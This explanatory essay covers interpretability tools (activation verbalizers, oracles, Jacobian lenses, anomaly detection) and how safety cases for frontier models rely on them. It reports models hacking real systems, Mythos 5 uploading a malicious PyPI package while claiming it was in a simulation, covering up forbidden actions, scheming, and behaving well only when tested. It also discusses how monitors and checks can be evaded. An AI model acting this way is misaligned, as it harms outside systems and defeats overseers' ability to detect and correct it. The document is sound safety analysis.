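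The verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer a plausible explanation that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of such tools, makes this objection and adds that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the explanation. Conversely, a model trained to respond to a secret trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it.

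For now, the tool has to generate too much text for constant use. At 500 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. An investigator has to choose which activations to explain, so the tool is better suited to auditing suspicious transcripts than to live monitoring.

### Direct questions and single words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The training examples come from conversations where researchers know the right answer, often because a prompt told the model how to behave. An overseer can then ask about a specific property directly, rather than relying on an explanation to mention it.

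The question also influences the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple wording changes shifted their scores by about 10 percent. One oracle fabricated an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks. The team had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made these problems worse. An unprompted mention of deception is still better evidence than a "yes" to a question about it, because the question may have suggested the answer.

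The Jacobian lens, another recent Anthropic method, gives a list of tokens instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output of a computation would change if each input rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which converts an activation into tokens related to what the model represents there. Some positions contribute very noisy slopes. In October 2026 Anthropic described a version called J++ that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readings. J++ was better than the original lens at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although it still has to filter out spurious tokens.

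Producing a list of tokens with a matrix multiplication takes far less compute than generating a paragraph, and it can't introduce a fabricated story. But the list shows little about how the concepts relate. "Test" and "deceive" might both appear because the model has detected a test for deception, or because it is planning to deceive the tester.

### Flagging unusual reasons

Every method so far produces something that a person can interpret, even if it is only a score for a named property. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead flags an output when the model produced it for unusual internal reasons, whatever they are, without explaining them.

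Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model predicts the same normal-looking picture for a different reason, which is that a thief will have replaced the diamond with a fake.

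More formally, let $f(x)$ be some measure of the model's output on input $x$, and let $D$ be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the deviation to explain is

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[f(x)\big]$$

ARC wants to find an explanation $\pi$ of why $f$ varies as it does on $D$, then measure how much of the new deviation $\pi$ accounts for. If $f$ averages 0 on the trusted inputs and equals 8 on the new one, an explanation that predicts 7.5 accounts for most of the deviation and leaves little cause for concern, while one that predicts 1 leaves 7 unexplained, and the detector raises an alarm. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, describes the test as whether the parts of the activations that explained a model's good performance on trusted inputs also suffice for the new one, which doesn't require anyone to understand those parts.

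If this method worked, it could catch a model that behaves well only while it is being observed. On trusted inputs, such a model's answers would depend on its beliefs about the facts, but when it betrayed its overseers they would depend on what served its plan. ARC acknowledges in its post that the method doesn't yet exist. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

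Simpler detectors skip the explanation and measure how unusual an activation is. A standard one uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the trusted activations:

$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

The detector's score gives more weight to directions in which trusted activations hardly vary. Suppose the two coordinates of an activation vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to the score along the first coordinate and 25 along the second. The detector therefore measures how unusual the model's internal state is, which is only a proxy for whether the model produced its output for an unusual reason.

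### Experiments and the problem of false alarms

ARC proposed backdoors as a first test. Someone trains a model to behave normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger, and the detector has to recognize those inputs when they arrive. ARC expected this to be far easier than determining in advance whether a model has a backdoor.

EleutherAI, an open research group, built a similar test with what it calls quirky models. Its *MAD research update* describes a model that learned to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detector had to tell the two behaviors apart without labels. The first results were strong, but the later study *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tried many detectors on quirky models and found none that worked across all models and tasks, though some separated the two behaviors well on certain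 tasks. The test also favors the detector, because the researchers trained the model to answer in two distinct ways. A shift from honest to strategic answers that arose naturally might produce a weaker signal.

The main objection is that something novel may be harmless. Relating anomalies to bad behavior was one of the core problems Filan (2023) discussed in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research plan, points out that many inputs after release will differ somewhat from those in training, and that a method which flags a large share of them is no solution. A detector that flagged 1 percent of a million requests would give reviewers 10,000 cases, most of them presumably harmless. ARC tries to avoid this by looking for unusual reasons for a model's behavior instead of unusual inputs, but acknowledges in its post that a model may behave anomalously on an innocent input.

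Danger need not be novel, either. If the trusted examples already include undetected deception, the mechanism behind it counts as normal and sets off no alarm. The method therefore depends on a set of examples that someone has verified, and verification gets harder as models take on work that people can't easily check. There may also be pairs of mechanisms that differ in an important way but that no practical method can tell apart, a possibility ARC took seriously enough to examine in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

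### Why two laboratories changed course

The largest interpretability teams have changed what they work on because full explanation has limits and these partial methods show promise. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing problems that matter for safety, using whatever method works, and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

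Their reasons come partly from their own work on SAEs in 2024, when they mainly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In hindsight, they couldn't say what a lower but still nonzero error meant. They learned more from tasks with clear outcomes, including a test that contradicted the prediction that SAE probes would generalize better. Their leading example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the model's evaluation awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from zero to about 8 percent, and finding this did not require a full account of the model.

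In its statement, the team did not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless or say that it should stop. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been blunter in an interview with Wiblin, who described the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead" in his summary.

Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that priorities had shifted substantially toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on text-based tools, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

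The change also reflects new needs. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When overseers can learn less from what a model writes, they have more reason to read its activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to find out why soon after each incident.

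### The case for continuing full reverse-engineering

Conditions have improved since the Google DeepMind statement, which is one argument for continuing. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that AI agents can run the necessary experiments on a scale no human team could manage. This is a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons falls well short of explaining a decision to deceive. The hypothesis still weakens the claim that the full program had reached a dead end, since much of the disappointment came from SAEs.

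Others object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that internal methods are resource-intensive and must compete on practical tasks with simpler methods that never look inside the model. Only research that does better on those tasks then survives, even if it adds nothing to understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind statement argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries and would have achieved less by trying. Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity-driven research, but they want it checked regularly against a concrete task because they found it easy to fool themselves.

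Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the hope of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Whether to pursue that hope depends partly on how much time is left, because an interpretability method that takes ten years to develop can't help with a system that arrives in two. A monitor that works on today's models may also fail on a system able to anticipate it. These two risks alone might be reason enough for an overseer to want research on both interpretability and monitoring.

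The text-based tools also depend on the older research on mechanisms. Anthropic used an attribution graph to check the explanation of the rigged sum, and used an earlier search for features to choose the layer for the hidden-objective audit. If work on mechanisms stopped, the text-based tools would still produce fluent explanations, but researchers would have fewer independent ways to check which were true.

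## What can a safety case claim while part of the model is unexplained?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can explain all of it. Some developers now justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, but those systems came with design documents, and the billions of learned numbers in a language model do not.

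### How the argument fits together

A safety case has one main claim, such as "This model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe when our staff use it for research." The claim includes the setting because a model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe with access to a company's servers. Subclaims support the main claim, and evidence supports each subclaim. This structure lets a critic point to the step that fails.

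Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4 was the first from a leading AI company to address misalignment. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work, involving hundreds of people, that produced a 60-page report on nine routes to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report.

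For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the risk into two factors, because a model can do harm only if it tries something harmful and succeeds:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of attempting harm and safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, the risk of a successful attempt would be 1 in 1,000. Anthropic gives its ratings in words instead of numbers. Interpretability could lower the estimated chance of an attempt by showing what a model is disposed to do. Monitors that read activations could lower the chance that an attempt succeeds by catching it in progress.

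### Presence, cause and absence

Interpretability might support a claim that a harmful mechanism is present, that a known mechanism caused a particular incident, or that no harmful mechanism is present. The unexplained part of the model affects these claims very differently.

Leaving part of the model unexplained hardly weakens a claim that something is present in it. Wang and colleagues got malicious answers from GPT-4o when they steered it with the "toxic persona" latent, and that result holds however much else in GPT-4o their SAE failed to reconstruct. Anthropic makes the same type of claim in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, where it reports that its interpretability analyses indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. Such a finding could be a false positive, but researchers can check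 for that by running controls on the part they found.

Claims about causes are harder to support. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's first report treated those statements as sincere.

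Investigators later edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from different points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behavior, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. Interpretability contributed little to this conclusion beyond weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The company also searched its training data but found no definitive root cause.

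The unexplained part of a model could contain other causes of a behavior. But investigators who have a transcript can change one thing at a time and see whether the behavior changes, without explaining the whole model.

A claim of absence has no incident to rerun. Suppose the chance that a model contains some harmful mechanism is $p$ before anyone looks, and a search would find the mechanism with probability $d$ if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance falls to

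$$P(\text{mechanism} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1 - pd}$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that the model contains a given mechanism is 10 percent, and a search would find that mechanism with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1 percent if $d$ is 0.9, but only to 5.3 percent if $d$ is 0.5. If $d$ is 0.13, roughly the success rate of Anthropic's text-based tool in the hidden-objective audit, the chance is still 8.8 percent. The unexplained part of the activation lowers $d$, because a search can't find a mechanism in a part that the tool doesn't show. Since nobody knows which mechanisms are there, nobody knows how much to reduce $d$.

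### What an average can hide

One might hope that a small remainder leaves little room for anything dangerous. But researchers measure the remainder as an average over many tokens, and a rare mechanism barely affects an average. Suppose a mechanism is active on one token in a million and makes up half of the variance there. If every token has the same total variance, missing the mechanism entirely adds

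$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.0000005$$

to the unexplained share, or 5 in 10 million. An SAE that would otherwise leave 10 percent unexplained leaves 10.00005 percent. If the share varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it would take about 10 billion tokens to shrink the sampling error to the size of this difference. A sample of 247,000 tokens, the number Engels and colleagues used to study SAE errors, would have only a 22 percent chance of including the mechanism even once. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would activate it about a thousand times daily.

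Reducing the average error from 10 to 5 percent would therefore give reviewers almost no information about this mechanism. Checking the error on each token works better, because the error would be unusually large wherever the mechanism was active. But if one ordinary token in 10,000 has an equally large error for some harmless reason, reviewers would find a hundred harmless cases for every dangerous one. And if the mechanism responds only to a situation that never comes up in testing, it won't affect any measurement. Theorists have also proved that no practical inspection can find certain planted behaviors in some kinds of model.

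Behavioral testing has the same weakness. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on similar inputs is below about $3/n$. A million clean tests therefore can't rule out three failures per million on those inputs, or any failure rate in situations the tests left out. Interpretability appealed to people writing safety cases partly because it seemed that understanding a model's mechanisms would let researchers predict its behavior on inputs nobody had tried.

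### Early sketches of the argument

Anthropic's original 2023 scaling policy suggested that safety measures for more dangerous models might include using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. A year later, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched parts of a safety case for models with sophisticated strategic abilities. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on controls that would contain a model even if it tried to do harm, and a third on an analysis of the incentives in training. The sketches were not company policy, and Grosse wrote that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

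An interpretability case of this kind argues that the model is not doing the deceptive reasoning that sabotage would require. To get from "we saw no such reasoning" to "there is none", a developer has to make strong assumptions about coverage:

- Serious sabotage requires deceptive reasoning, so a harmful habit without any plan behind it would not be enough.
- The reasoning appears in parts of the model that the tools can read, and doesn't depend on the reconstruction error.
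- Researchers would recognize the reasoning if they saw it.
- The inputs they examined include situations in which the model would attempt sabotage.

There is evidence against taking the middle two for granted, since latents labeled "deception" were mostly inactive while models lied in the lying game. The fourth would be a problem even with a perfect tool, because a complete account of a model's activations on harmless prompts doesn't show what the model would do on other prompts.

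In 2024, Balesni and coworkers asked how a developer could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model deliberately tried to get around them. Evaluations can provide evidence for each of these claims without anyone finding a scheming feature or showing that none exists. The researchers also considered direct evidence that a model is aligned as possible further support. They acknowledged that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions in their arguments.

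The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm gets weaker as models improve. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the company considered, so Anthropic could not rule out any route to harm on the basis of limited access alone. Once a model can scheme, a developer has to rely more on safeguards or on evidence about what the model is trying to do.

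### Explanations that prove a bound

With most explanations of a model, the reader has to judge whether the unexplained part is important. In 2024, Gross and coworkers proposed a stricter standard called compact proofs. Researchers turn their explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number, then score the explanation by how high that number is and how little computation the proof takes.

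They tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. With ten numbers there are more than $10^{18}$ lists, far too many to try. But if the model works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can use that to cover huge groups of lists at once. The team wrote 102 proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

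The unexplained part weakens the bound because a proof has to assume the worst about it. Let $\hat{m}$ be the margin by which the explanation predicts that the right answer will beat the best wrong one. If unexplained part $i$ can change this margin by at most $\epsilon_i$, the proof establishes only that the real margin satisfies

$$m \ge \hat{m} - \sum_i \epsilon_i$$

Suppose the predicted margin is 3 and each unexplained part can change it by up to 0.5. With four such parts, the margin is at least 1, so the answer is certainly right. With eight, the proof guarantees only that the margin is at least −1, so the answer might be wrong. If the eight errors had random signs, they would typically add up to about 1.4, and the model would usually still be right. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without showing that it happens. Gross and coworkers identified compounding structureless errors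 as a key obstacle.

A safety case that claims a behavior is absent should use a worst-case bound over every input for the unexplained part of the model, because an average can hide a rare mechanism. However, that bound may be useless for a large model. Researchers can list every input and correct answer for a task like finding the largest number, but nobody has a formal definition of "does not deceive the user", and the errors in a large model pass through far more steps.

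### A brain scan or one more layer

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set out the most ambitious public goal. Anthropic's long-run aim was a "brain scan" that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. The company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about the timing of a sophisticated and reliable scan for very advanced AI, but bet strongly that it would arrive within five to ten years.

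By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. That would mean the company had found perhaps 3 percent. The share may be even lower, since most latents in the largest dictionary were dead. Amodei described the recent work on circuits as a reason for optimism and expected automation to find many more of them.

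Detecting "most model problems" is also too weak a standard to support a claim that a problem is absent. A scan that detected nine problems in ten could be very useful to a developer, who would fix those nine, but it could still miss the one that mattered, especially if the problems it missed were the rare ones.

In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools leave errors and miss concepts, so finding no sign of deception doesn't rule it out. He also doubted that studying a model's behavior would be reliable enough, since a capable model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. A developer should therefore combine interpretability with other imperfect methods. An interpretability check is valuable even with a high error rate if it catches some cases that the other methods miss.

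Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei wrote that every advance increases our ability to diagnose problems, and that this was "not an all-or-nothing matter". They disagree mainly about whether to plan on a scan good enough to support a claim of absence. The evidence up to December 2026 favors Nanda, since even Anthropic doesn't yet treat its text-based monitors as a primary line of defense. But Amodei's deadline is still a year away, and the field has changed quickly before.

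### Whether the checks fail together

A case that relies on several weak checks assumes that they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each check misses 20 percent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, two checks both miss 4 percent and four checks all miss 0.16 percent. But suppose that 10 percent of dangerous models have some property, such as recognizing tests, that defeats every check. Let $c$ be that share and $q$ the miss rate on the other models. Then $n$ checks all miss a share of

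$$c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

Suppose no check can detect 10 percent of dangerous models, and each check independently misses a share $q$ of the rest. If each check misses 20 percent of dangerous models overall, $q$ is about 11 percent. Two checks together would then miss 11.1 percent of dangerous models, and four would miss 10.01 percent. Adding more checks cannot reduce the share below 10 percent.

Anthropic's conclusions depend on its lines of evidence being independent, and its *Alignment Risk Update* describes them as "often independent". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, a review of how the company trained the models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and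 the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaved well whenever it might be caught could undermine at least two of them, because it would look fine in the assessment and its predecessors might have looked fine for the same reason.

The hacking incidents provide a small real-world test, because Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the same biased reasoning that accompanied the attack led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The classifiers that look for hacking in Claude Fable 5, the version of the model with more safeguards, would have blocked all three of the main incidents. Their task was narrower and did not require determining whether the model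 believed it was in a simulation.

Reading activations should add some independent evidence, since a model's written excuses don't directly determine its internal state. But that evidence isn't fully independent. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might share the model's blind spots. Researchers also tend to develop probes and behavioral tests on the same small set of deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors in the argument but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

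Training can also make checks less independent. Amodei compared the ideal procedure to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. If training removes only what the scan detects, the second scan will look clean whether or not the problem is gone. Anthropic discussed this risk in its April update as "Goodharting", after the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

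Researchers could measure how often checks fail together by running every check on the same set of models with planted behaviors. *AuditBench* has 56 such models. If two checks each missed 14 of them and their misses were independent, both checks would miss the same model in 3.5 cases on average. If they missed 12 of the same models, the second check would catch only two that the first had missed. A safety case should report how many models both checks missed, because each check's own miss rate would be the same in either situation.

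### What the 2026 reports used interpretability for

Interpretability usually has a supporting role in these documents. In an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists "exploratory" interpretability work as part of the evidence that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. By April, the company said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of this work on recent models. It relied more on its experience with earlier models than on interpretability, but gave that experience less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability.

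Researchers went further in the June assessment of Mythos 5, monitoring activations for awareness that the model didn't express, including awareness of misbehaving and of being tested or graded. They found that the model seemed to think about a grader more often as training progressed. They also suppressed internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's pre-release audit did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the hacking incidents. The company had never tested the model on a security exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. White-box analysis on other prompts could show that the model recognized some of its actions as wrong, but it didn't show how far the model would go in such an exercise.

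Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The card puts its white-box analyses under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". This makes their role clearer but creates a different kind of dependence. If behavioral tests count as evidence only because internal measurements suggest that the model wasn't behaving well just for the tests, an error in those measurements undermines the behavioral evidence too. An internal monitor that independently catches bad behavior doesn't have this problem.

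Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The alignment assessment in its system card also includes a white-box section, along with tests of the model's ability to evade oversight and control its written reasoning. The company kept the risk rating at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating but called such judgments "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides whether it adds up to a new level of risk. Mowshowitz wanted to know what result on the biology tests would have changed the decision. One could ask the same about the white-box analyses, because an analysis shouldn't be used to support a lower rating if none of its possible results could have raised it.

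The August report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without writing the steps down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 has improved at this kind of reasoning, which makes the claim harder to support and makes the safety case depend more on reading activations, which are only partly explained.

Anthropic partly respects this limit in how it words its claims. In the August report, it claims that pervasive severe misalignment is very unlikely to exist. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it relies on safeguards to limit that harm. This distinction makes sense because rare mechanisms are easier to miss. The report's list of main limitations includes undetected evaluation awareness and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected, but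 it omits how much of the model the tools leave unexplained.

### What regulators ask for

Anthropic could leave interpretability out of these documents and still meet its main legal obligations, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary and it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

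The California law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Companies that sign the European code agree to submit a report on each covered model justifying why the model's risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. The code lists models with deliberately planted flaws as one possible source of evidence. Neither regime requires developers to explain a model's mechanisms or sets a minimum for how much of the model the developer's tools must cover.

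Amodei argued in 2025 that a legal requirement to scan models would be premature because it wasn't clear what a law should require. That is still a fair objection. A rule capping unexplained variance at 5 percent, for example, would reward developers for reconstructing common features better but do nothing about a mechanism active on one token in a million. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Disclosure is useful only if it includes the numbers a reader needs to estimate how likely a search was to succeed.

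### What an honest case would disclose

A developer should first state which layers, token positions and kinds of text the tools covered, and give both the average error and its distribution across tokens. It should also report how much of the influence on relevant behavior passed through error nodes, and how often the method failed to give an explanation. The estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts is more informative than a dozen successful diagrams.

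Failed searches matter as much as successful ones. If a team looks for 20 behaviors it knows a model has and finds two, publishing only the two successes would make the method look far better than it is. The team should also describe searches that found nothing when nobody knew whether the behavior was there, including which latents or directions it tested, on which prompts, and what result would have counted as success. Anthropic was similarly candid about the hacking incidents. It reported that its audit had missed the problem, that one of its monitors would have missed it too, and that its first explanation had relied too heavily on what the model wrote.

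Tests on models with planted behaviors are the best available way to estimate $d$, the chance that a search would succeed. These tests need clean models as controls to count false alarms. Sample size also matters, because a method that finds the planted behavior in 20 models out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of almost 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The developer should say how it planted the behaviors, since tools tend to do better on models trained on descriptions of their own behavior.

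Even a good result may not carry over to the model being released. Anthropic had deliberately produced some misaligned models, but had not found that small changes to its normal training readily made a model coherently or subtly misaligned. It warned that this result gave limited reassurance about Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in those experiments.

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic removes text from its public reports when it thinks publication would reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse a model. It gives an internal team that tests its arguments and some outside reviewers access to the removed text, and asks them whether the removals are appropriate. A published list of what a monitor fails to catch could help someone evade it, so a developer could give those details to reviewers and publish only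 the overall miss rates, the number of models tested and the reviewers' judgment.
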